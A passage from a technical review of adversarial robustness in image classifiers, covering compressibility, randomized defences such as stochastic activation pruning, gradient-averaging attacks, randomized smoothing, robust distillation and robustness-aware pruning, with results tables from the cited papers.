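Some networks are easy to compress because a few of their parts largely determine their output. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this concentration also makes the networks easier to attack. They study layers in which a few neurons have most of the weight, and layers in which a few singular values are much larger than the rest. A singular value is the factor by which a layer's weight matrix stretches input changes in a particular direction.

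For singular values, their theorem limits the largest one, σ₁:

σ₁ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − b) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖

Here h is the width of the layer and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which measures their overall scale. The k largest singular values make up all but a fraction r of the total, and the smallest of those k is (1 − b) times the largest, σ₁. The proof uses two facts about the sum of these k values. It is at least k(1 − b)σ₁, and it equals (1 − r) times the total of all h singular values, which is at most √h · ‖W‖.

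Suppose a layer has 100 singular values and an overall scale of 10. If all the singular values are equal, each is 1 and the layer cannot enlarge any change to its input. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, and an attacker who finds one of the four corresponding directions can make a change five times larger. The theorem's limit is exact in the first case but is 25 in the second, which is uninformative because no singular value can exceed the overall scale of 10. Barsbey and colleagues accept a looser limit in return for a formula that separates the effect of structure from that of scale.

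A second theorem multiplies the limits for all the layers, with a correction for how well the strongest directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a two-class network, this gives an upper limit on how much an attack of a given size can raise the average loss, so a high value allows for vulnerability without proving it. The theorem applies to fully connected ReLU networks without biases, assumes for simplicity that every layer is equally compressible, and compares layers of the same overall scale. Deleting the small singular values of a finished layer leaves the largest one unchanged, so the theorem is a reason to worry about training a network to be compressible, rather than about the deletion itself.

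To test whether real networks behave this way, Barsbey and colleagues first trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units, penalising the sum of its singular values while holding the overall scale constant. With a stronger penalty, they could remove more singular values without losing accuracy, but the network became much less accurate under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The adversarial changes also lined up more closely with the layer's dominant directions, as the theory predicts.

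More compressible networks were less robust in tests with convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, even with adversarial training. The same pattern appeared in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when it was fine-tuned with a penalty that encouraged sparsity. In a small network with two hidden layers, the theoretical limit had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured effect of attacks.

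Another experiment tested universal adversarial examples, in which a single change fools a network on many images. Making the network more compressible made it more vulnerable to these examples, while increasing the scale of its weights made it more vulnerable only to ordinary attacks. This supports the idea that compressible networks have a few sensitive directions that are the same for every image.

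These results weaken the hope that a network designed for compression will be robust as a side effect, but they do not directly contradict Guo and colleagues, who removed individual weights rather than concentrating a layer's weight in a few neurons or directions. When Barsbey and colleagues removed whole filters from two adversarially trained networks, the one trained to be compressible kept more of its accuracy after heavy pruning, both with and without an attack. But its accuracy never exceeded that of the other network before pruning.

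They recommend combining moderate pruning with quantisation or distillation, and cite Pavlitska and colleagues' review in support. But their theory does not cover quantisation, and the review omits some of the strongest evidence against quantisation as a defence.

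## Random networks and the argument from unpredictability

A pruned or quantised network normally gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker can test a change before using it. Several researchers have tried to remove this predictability by making the network random. Their argument has a weak form and a strong form, which differ in when the randomness occurs.

In the weak form, the randomness comes from training, which starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order. Two networks with the same architecture and data therefore end up with slightly different boundaries between classes, and an attack computed for one may fail on the other. In the strong form, the network also changes at random each time it runs, so even an attacker who has every weight does not know which version will classify the image.

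Only the weak form of the argument applies to distilled and contractive networks, because their weights stay the same after training. Randomness in training hinders some transfer attacks, as Zhao and colleagues found with DeepFool on MNIST. But it gives no protection when the attacker has the same network that will classify the image, which is why direct attacks succeeded on both types of network.

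*Faults That Fortify* (2026) describes a method with the same limitation. The method lowers the graphics processor's voltage during training to introduce random hardware effects, but the finished network is deterministic. A white-box attacker therefore faces no uncertainty, and any robustness must come from the learned weights.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, applied the strong form to networks that were already trained. Their method, SAP, removes a random set of activations from each layer every time the network runs. For a layer with activations h₁ to hₙ, it takes four steps:

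1. Divide the size of each activation by the total to get a probability, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.
2. Draw r times from the activations with these probabilities, allowing the same one to come up repeatedly.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, which is 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

For a layer with activations of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and four draws, this gives:

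| Activation | Probability per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last step keeps each activation's average at its original value. The third activation, for example, is 3.39 in 59% of runs and zero in the rest, which averages 2. Large activations nearly always survive, so the network keeps most of its accuracy without retraining. In a linear network, the average output would equal the original network's output, and an attacker could lower the correct class's average lead by attacking the original. Real networks are not linear, so the two outputs match only approximately.

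Dhillon and colleagues justified the randomness with game theory, treating attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the defender has two networks, A and B, and the attacker has two possible changes to an image, one of which fools only A and the other only B. The attacker always wins if the defender always uses A, but either change works only half the time if the defender picks a network at random each time, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

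The random choice helps the defender only because neither change fools both networks. If a third change fools both A and B, the attacker can use it every time and the random choice doesn't help. The theory also concerns the best possible mixed strategy, whereas SAP sets its probabilities from the sizes of the activations, not by solving the game.

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, with as many draws in each layer as it had activations. They used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method that could change each colour value by 1, 2 or 4 brightness levels. When attacking SAP directly, they averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

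| Network and attack | No attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, direct attack | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| SAP, direct attack | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP, examples computed on the original network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

The attack computed without SAP did more damage than the attack computed with it, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. Dhillon and colleagues explained that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need more computation. Their attack was also very short, with at most four steps that each changed a value by one level.

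Dhillon and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to weights and activations, multiplied them by random factors, and dropped weights at random. None of these methods matched SAP, and they left open why.

### Random weights and dropout

Galloway and colleagues made one layer of a binary network random. The network stores a full-precision value w for each weight in that layer, and each time it runs, it sets the weight to +1 with probability (w + 1)/2, limited to between 0 and 1, and to −1 otherwise. If w is 0.6, the weight is +1 in 80% of runs and −1 in 20%, which averages 0.6. On average, the random layer has the same weights as a full-precision layer.

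After 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on MNIST, the smallest random network classified 71% of the images correctly, compared with 1.8% for the best full-precision network. Galloway and colleagues argued that the attacker faces a different network at every step and so goes on a "wild goose chase". But after 1,000 steps the random network's accuracy had fallen to 38%, compared with 19% for the deterministic binary network. Galloway and colleagues did not average the gradients over several draws of the random network, and an attack that did so might have lowered its accuracy further.

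The random networks did poorly in a transfer test that did not use their gradients. Galloway and colleagues trained several kinds of network on adversarial examples and attacked them through a substitute model. The random networks classified 56% to 78% of the images correctly, while deterministic binary networks with learned scaling reached 95% to 96%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, left dropout on in one layer after training. As *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) points out, defensive dropout drops units regardless of the size of their activations, whereas SAP favours keeping large activations. Wang and colleagues chose the highest dropout rate that kept the loss of accuracy on unaltered images acceptable.

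On MNIST, dropping half the units reduced the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 100% to 13.89% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43.33% of the time against dropout and 77.78% of the time against Wang and colleagues' own version of SAP. Their attacker knew the dropout rates and computed gradients on randomly sampled sub-networks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the high variance of these gradients. But an attacker can reduce the variance by averaging, which Wang and colleagues do not report trying. Dhillon and colleagues did average the gradients when they used the fast gradient sign method to attack networks with dropout, and they found that dropout gave little protection.

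Khan, Sha and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, made every weight in a network random. The network learns a mean and a variance for each weight and draws a new value from the resulting normal distribution whenever it runs. The variances tend to shrink during training, so the researchers set a minimum variance and gradually raised it. On MNIST, a small network of this kind had 97.87% accuracy without an attack. Its accuracy was 94.86% under the fast gradient sign method and 78.42% under DeepFool, compared with zero for an ordinary network under both attacks.

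Khan and colleagues describe versions of these attacks that stop as soon as the network misclassifies the image. As in a transfer attack, a slightly larger change might also fool the next random draw of the network. They also write that averaging several runs could improve accuracy but would reduce robustness, so they use only one. If they are right, much of the protection comes from the noise in each run, and the average network is more vulnerable.

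### Averaging over the randomness

The standard attack on random networks began as a way to make adversarial objects for the physical world. An altered image may stop fooling a classifier when the camera angle or lighting changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore looked for changes that work on average over many random transformations t. They called the method expectation over transformation. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

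∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The attacker draws several transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each and moves along the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. Their flat adversarial images were assigned the attacker's chosen class under an average of 96.4% of random transformations. The same averaging works when the network is random instead of the viewpoint.

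Suppose that brightening a pixel changes the correct class's lead at a rate of −10 in half of a network's random versions and +6 in the other half. The average rate is −2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But the sign of a single draw is wrong half the time, and an attack that follows it moves back and forth without making progress. Averaging before taking the sign makes mistakes much rarer:

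| Draws averaged | Chance of moving the pixel the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Ten draws can be enough, because a long attack takes many steps and the correct moves outnumber the mistakes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied this method to SAP in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a numerical fault in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% with changes of up to 0.015 (about 4 brightness levels) and to zero with changes of up to 0.031. Dhillon and colleagues had reported 76.7% at 4 levels and 83.3% without an attack, though the two groups may have used different networks.

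In a further test, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if SAP misclassified the image in all ten runs. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%, so most of the adversarial examples fooled nearly every version of the network.

Averaging alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups' results, because Dhillon and colleagues had also used ten draws per step. The later attack took at least 100 steps instead of four and corrected the exploding gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients* states that the original tests of SAP used only a single step, but they included a four-step test.

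The numerical fault may also explain why other kinds of noise did not work, which Dhillon and colleagues left as an open question. An activation near zero has a tiny chance of surviving, and SAP divides by that chance. The chance depends on the image, so the attacker's gradient must pass through this calculation. Dhillon and colleagues' random pruning of weights used the same formula, but weights do not depend on the image, and that method gave no clear robustness.

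*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a test that could have separated the two problems. The attacker first fixes one random draw and attacks the resulting deterministic network. If this attack fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

### What the attacker still has to overcome

Randomness can force an attacker to make a larger change if the network's versions have different weaknesses. Suppose a network has two equally likely versions, and the correct class leads by 5 in both. Moving the image in one direction lowers the first version's lead by 50 per unit of distance and leaves the second's unchanged. Moving it in a perpendicular direction does the reverse. Fooling a known version takes a distance of 0.1, while fooling both takes 0.1 in each direction, or an L2 distance of 0.141.

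That 41% increase comes from combining two networks with unrelated weaknesses, not from unpredictability. If the defender ran both versions every time and averaged their logits, the nearest adversarial example would be at the same distance of 0.141. Versions of a SAP or dropout network share all their weights, so their weaknesses are likely to overlap much more.

Randomly choosing among many versions of a network does not necessarily protect it. Dropout on a layer of 200 units can produce 2²⁰⁰ different sub-networks, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a change that fools a moderate number of random draws often fools new ones too. Another defence, examined in *Obfuscated Gradients*, randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and padded it to a fixed size, which allowed about 12,500 combinations. Its designers had called an attack over many more of these combinations "computationally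 impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging over random samples, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

Averaging requires more computation, so an attack that uses ten draws per step takes about ten times as long as one that uses a single draw. The same paper argues that increasing the attack time from one second to ten does not make a network more robust. The delay may matter to an attacker who has to work in real time, but it does not remove the adversarial examples.

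Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most random defences lack enough randomness to withstand ordinary PGD. The defence makes a new random draw at each step, so an attack with many steps can average over the randomness without computing several gradients at each step.

Random answers can also help an attacker who can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A deterministic network that classifies an adversarial image correctly will do so every time, but a random network that is correct in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of being correct ten times in a row. The attacker can submit the same image each time and needs no gradients.

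*ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binary networks, says that earlier work has shown the robustness of Galloway and colleagues' random approach to be fake. That is plausible, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not attack that network, defensive dropout, or Khan and colleagues' random weights. SAP's failure is a good reason to distrust the reported figures for these methods, but it does not show how robust they are.

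### The defenders' reply

Some researchers argue that randomness has an advantage. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random classifier can outperform it in their game-theoretic model of attack and defence. Their own random classifier had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

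The theorem shows that some randomness can help, as in the example with networks A and B, but not that any particular kind of noise does. A random classifier's accuracy is also an average over draws. If an attack fools 60% of the draws for an image, that image still counts as 40% correct, although an attacker who can try several times would probably succeed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless it has a principled role in them.

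*Stochastic Security* (2020) makes a different objection, that attackers declare success too early. It treats the defence as the average of the network's outputs over all the random draws, and argues that an attacker must use enough draws to estimate that average accurately, because fooling a single draw could be luck. This is a fair standard for testing, but adopting it means giving up the argument from unpredictability. The average is deterministic, and the defence is only as robust as the averaged network.

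The case for randomness is stronger when the attacker cannot see inside the network. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad and Karame, 2018) found that carefully designed randomness could resist attackers with partial or no knowledge of the network without much loss of accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor to mislead attackers who rely on output scores. The paper tested this defence against Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and in the main test the attack averaged the scores over up to ten queries per step. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence, while the paper reports that random scaling still cut the success rate by at least about 45%. A white-box attacker could read the logits before they are scaled, much as Carlini and Wagner undid the effect of temperature.

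Researchers still report robustness against white-box attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 86.81% accuracy on unaltered images for a random CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 79.80% after 10 steps of PGD and 76.10% after 100, with a budget of 8/255, five restarts and gradients averaged over five draws. The paper also used AutoAttack, Square Attack and transferred examples, which makes this a much harder test than SAP originally faced. But five draws may be too few, and the paper warns that researchers easily overestimate the robustness of random defences. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, say that random changes to the input can stop weak attacks but do less against sophisticated ones.

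### Randomised smoothing

Averaging defeats SAP, but another defence uses averaging to guarantee robustness. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g returns the most probable class under the noise, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) sets out:

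g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this vote under the L2 distance. If the winning class has probability p, greater than one half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

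The worst case is a flat boundary between two classes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 84% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side. The boundary is then one standard deviation, or 0.5, from the image. Moving the image by 0.5 towards it shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount and leaves half on each side. With any other shape of boundary, the attacker has to move the image at least as far to change the vote. In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

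The guarantee holds whatever attack is used, even if the attacker knows the weights and the amount of noise and averages as many gradients as they like. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs against any change with an L2 distance below 0.5. That limit is still very small. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each colour value by about a third of a brightness level.

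To test whether unpredictability contributes to smoothing, Lucas and colleagues used the same noise patterns for every prediction. Under PGD, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original work. They concluded that the robustness comes from combining the model's answers for many points near the image.

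Their results for another defence, DiffPure, are less clear-cut. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Making it deterministic, by using one fixed noise pattern instead of fresh noise each time, reduced its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the accuracy of the random version. An attacker could easily average over three known patterns, so the higher figures may partly reflect a weakness in the attack.

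*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a more general result about replacing a random classifier with a majority vote over fixed draws from it. If every allowed change to an image fools clearly fewer than half of the possible draws, a vote over enough draws will probably resist all the changes. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of allowed changes. The vote can do worse than the random classifier on images where an attack fools more than half of the draws but not all. The random classifier is still right some of the time on those images, but an attacker can repeat the attack until it works.

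A random network can also have a guarantee that doesn't come from its randomness. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) adds random masks to a network whose layers strictly limit how much they can enlarge a change. The masks raise the paper's limit from 1 to 2. By the bound m/L from the discussion of contractive networks, this halves the guaranteed distance for the same lead, so the masks have to improve robustness in some other way to make up for the loss.

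## Distillation and compression combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training finds adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Unlike defensive distillation, it still gives substantial robustness under strong attacks. But it is slow and works best with large networks, so researchers now use distillation and pruning to transfer that robustness to smaller ones.

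### Training against the worst case

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) expressed attack and defence as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. In practice, each training step has three parts:

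1. Start from a random point within the limit around each image.
2. Take several steps of PGD to raise the loss.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

If the loss for an image stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed change, the correct class always has a probability above one half, and no attack within the limit can succeed. But PGD may miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not prove that every such attack will fail.

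To check how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It reached many different adversarial examples, but their losses were similar and none was exceptionally high. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The experiment supports their conjecture but does not rule out rare, much worse examples.

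### Why rescaling the outputs does not help

Take the earlier example of a network in which the correct class leads by 5 and the slopes of that lead add up to 100, so that changing every pixel by 0.1 can reduce the lead to −5. With two classes, the table shows how the loss depends on the network's scale and slopes:

| Network | Lead, no attack | Lead, worst case | Loss, no attack | Loss, worst case |
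|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 5.0 |
| Logits multiplied by 100 | 500 | −500 | almost 0 | 500 |
| Logits divided by 100 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Slopes reduced to a total of 20 | 5 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Defensive distillation mainly makes the logits larger, which makes the worst-case loss much higher. Shrinking the logits brings the loss close to 0.69 but never below it. Training can get below 0.69 only by increasing the lead relative to its slopes, which moves the decision boundary further from the image.

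A decision boundary that lies some distance from every training image can be much more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Mądry and colleagues found that networks therefore need considerably more capacity to be robust than to classify unaltered images.

### Current accuracy and its cost

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest direct attacks and 64% under transfer attacks. Masked gradients would tend to make accuracy lower under transfer attacks than under direct ones.

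Results have improved considerably since then. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, tests networks with the attack ensemble AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with networks that had no adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on unaltered images.

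Averages over all the entries for each dataset are much lower:

| Dataset and limit | Networks | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Accuracy lost without an attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 |

The last column compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-100, the loss falls to 13.96 points when Bunzel includes only pairs with the same architecture.

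### Robust distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) combined adversarial training with distillation in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Their method transfers robustness from a large network, the teacher, to a small one, the student:

1. Train the teacher F adversarially.
2. Run F on the unaltered training images at temperature T and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. For each image, use ten steps of PGD to find a change δ that raises the student's loss for the correct class.
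4. Train the student S to give the adversarial image x + δ the same probabilities that F gave the unaltered image x.

The student's loss is

α · T² · KL(S(x + δ), F(x)) + (1 − α) · J(S(x), y)

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and the factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperature. The second term rewards the student for classifying the unaltered image correctly. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes that term.

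Defensive distillation trains the student to match the teacher only on unaltered images. When distillation is combined with adversarial training, the student must match the teacher's output at the worst point that PGD can find near each image, so large logits alone are not enough to make the loss low.

### What the student inherits

Goldblum and colleagues compared several teachers for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The table shows the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and adversarial images.

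| Teacher | Images used to train the student | No attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 84.18 | 44.61 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| WideResNet trained with TRADES | Unaltered | 85.6 | 21.69 |
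| WideResNet trained with TRADES | Adversarial | 82.63 | 50.42 |

A student trained only on unaltered images can gain most of its teacher's robustness. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy under PGD, and its student had 35.44% at temperature T = 1 and 38.65% at T = 100. The temperature made little difference, unlike in defensive distillation.

Whether the student inherits the teacher's robustness depends on the loss and on the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the correct labels just 5% of the weight in the loss, the student's accuracy under PGD fell from 38.21% to 9.65%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose to 91.58%. Another WideResNet teacher, trained with standard adversarial training, had an accuracy of 84.41% without an attack and 45.75% under PGD. Its student, trained on unaltered images, had 92.49% without an attack and 5.46% under PGD. This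 may be because the teacher was so confident about the training images that its soft labels were almost the same as hard ones.

Training the student on adversarial examples is more reliable and accounts for most of the robustness. Even with an ordinary, non-robust teacher, the student reached 44.61%. With a robust teacher, it reached about 50%, which is 3.5 points more than adversarial training achieved without a teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) similarly describes adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

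The MobileNetV2 student has about 5% as many weights as the WideResNet teacher and uses 1.4% as many multiply-add operations per image. Robust distillation therefore produces a network that takes much less computation to run, but training the student took 41 hours, the same as adversarial training. Distillation on unaltered images took five hours. A faster version of robust distillation also took about five hours, but its student had only 37.07% accuracy under PGD.

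### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

More robust teachers are now available, but they do not always produce more robust students. Lee and Chung (2025) studied this problem in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They distilled ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 from a strong teacher with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and a weaker one with about 57%. SAAD is their own method:

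| Training method | Teacher | Student, no attack (%) | Student, AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | None | 84.27 | 40.85 |
| TRADES | None | 82.70 | 46.46 |
| Goldblum and colleagues' method | Strong | 84.63 | 41.66 |
| Goldblum and colleagues' method | Weaker | 85.57 | 48.78 |
| SAAD | Strong | 84.27 | 50.34 |
| SAAD | Weaker | 85.78 | 52.69 |

Lee and Chung trace the problem to the teacher's overconfidence. The strong teacher remains almost certain of the correct class even on adversarial examples made for the student, so its soft labels are close to hard labels. Students of such teachers overfit, and their accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. When Lee and Chung mixed the correct labels into a good teacher's outputs, the student became less stable as the share of correct labels increased, which supports their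 explanation.

SAAD gives each training image a weight equal to the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example, so images on which the teacher is very confident have little influence. With three classes, teacher probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a weight of 1.03, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a weight of 0.11.

This raised the student's accuracy with the strong teacher by 8.7 points over Goldblum and colleagues' method, but the student was still more than 23 points less robust than its teacher. A MobileNetV2 student of the same teacher reached 82.04% accuracy without an attack and 49.88% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.79% and 46.50% for TRADES without a teacher. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that its distilled students outperform adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

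Lee and Chung argued in 2025 that the difference in size between teacher and student could not fully explain the failures, because teachers with the same architecture produced very different students. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) links the student's size to the number of training images it consistently misclassifies. For each student architecture, they trained 60 networks with six methods and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust point in training. Of the 50,000 training images, they found 8,979 for the small MobileNetV2 but only 1,559 for a large WideResNet.

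They call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. A large teacher may classify them confidently using features that the student cannot represent. In their theoretical model, a student that has to match this confidence memorises random noise in the images instead, and the noise eventually outweighs what it has learned. An uncertain teacher does not create this pressure. The proof uses a two-layer student that cannot detect one feature, so it shows how the failure can happen but does not prove that it happens in real networks. In their experiments on real images, teachers that were less certain about the unlearnable images tended to produce more robust students, which is consistent with the theory.

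### Training small networks from scratch

Pruning is another way to get a small robust network from a large one. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the large network is necessary by comparing small networks adversarially trained from scratch with networks of the same size pruned from larger ones.

Their method combines pruning with adversarial training. It keeps a second, sparse copy of the weights and alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on adversarial examples while pulling its weights towards the copy. The second updates the copy by keeping only the filters with the largest weights. Because whole filters are removed, the pruned network has the same shape as the small network trained from scratch.

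The table gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under PGD. The attack used 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Final network | Trained from scratch (%) | Pruned from a larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 |
| CIFAR-10 LeNet, smallest | 10.00 / 10.00 | 53.30 / 32.41 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 1/16 width | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.52 / 38.01 |
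| CIFAR-10 ResNet, half width | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |

The smallest MNIST network reached 98.25% accuracy with ordinary training, but only 11.35% with adversarial training from scratch. That is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network was probably calling every digit a 1. Other starting weights and optimisers almost never helped. The pruned network shows that a robust network of this size exists, so the difficulty is finding one by training from scratch.

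Ye and colleagues conclude that a small network trained from scratch cannot be both accurate and robust, but their ResNet results do not support such a strong claim. Pruning improved accuracy under attack by 3.6 points at the smallest size and by less than one point at half width.

### Pruning chosen by the robust loss

Standard pruning removes the smallest weights, but these are not always the least useful for robustness. Suppose an attacker can change each input by 0.1. A weight of 0.5 on an input of 0.05 adds 0.025 to the correct class's lead, but the attacker can use it to reduce the lead by 0.05. A weight of 0.2 on an input of 0.8 adds 0.16 and allows a reduction of only 0.02. Standard pruning would delete the weight of 0.2 first, although deleting the weight of 0.5 would make the network more robust.

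Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore let the adversarial loss decide which weights to remove. Their method, *HYDRA*, looks for a mask m of zeros and ones that minimises

E[ J_adv(θ ⊙ m) ], with at most k ones in m

where θ ⊙ m is the network with the masked weights set to zero and J_adv is its loss on adversarial examples. Since gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, HYDRA gives every weight an importance score and works as follows:

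1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Set each weight's initial score in proportion to the weight.
3. Run the network with only the k highest-scoring weights in each pass, ignoring the scores' signs, and use the adversarial loss to update all the scores. The weights themselves stay fixed.
4. Delete the low-scoring weights and retrain the rest adversarially.

HYDRA was designed to replace the rule of removing the smallest weights, although *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes it as a method that follows that rule. HYDRA's initial scores favour large weights, but training then changes the ranking.

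Sehwag and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of PGD, ten restarts and a limit of 8/255. The full network had 82.7% accuracy without an attack and 51.9% under PGD. The table gives the same two figures for the pruned networks:

| Weights removed | HYDRA (%) | Smallest weights removed (%) | Sparse network trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 74.7 / 45.6 |
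| 95% | 78.9 / 48.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 71.5 / 42.3 |
| 99% | 73.2 / 41.7 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

HYDRA's advantage over standard pruning grows as more weights are removed. AutoAttack, the stronger attack, lowered both networks' accuracy by similar amounts, to 48.3% for the full network and 44.8% for the 95% pruned one. Storing the remaining weights with 8 bits lowered each measure by less than half a point.

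The losses were much larger on ImageNet. With a limit of 4/255, a full ResNet-50 had 60.2% accuracy without an attack and 32.0% under PGD. Removing 95% of its weights with HYDRA reduced these to 47.1% and 21.4%.

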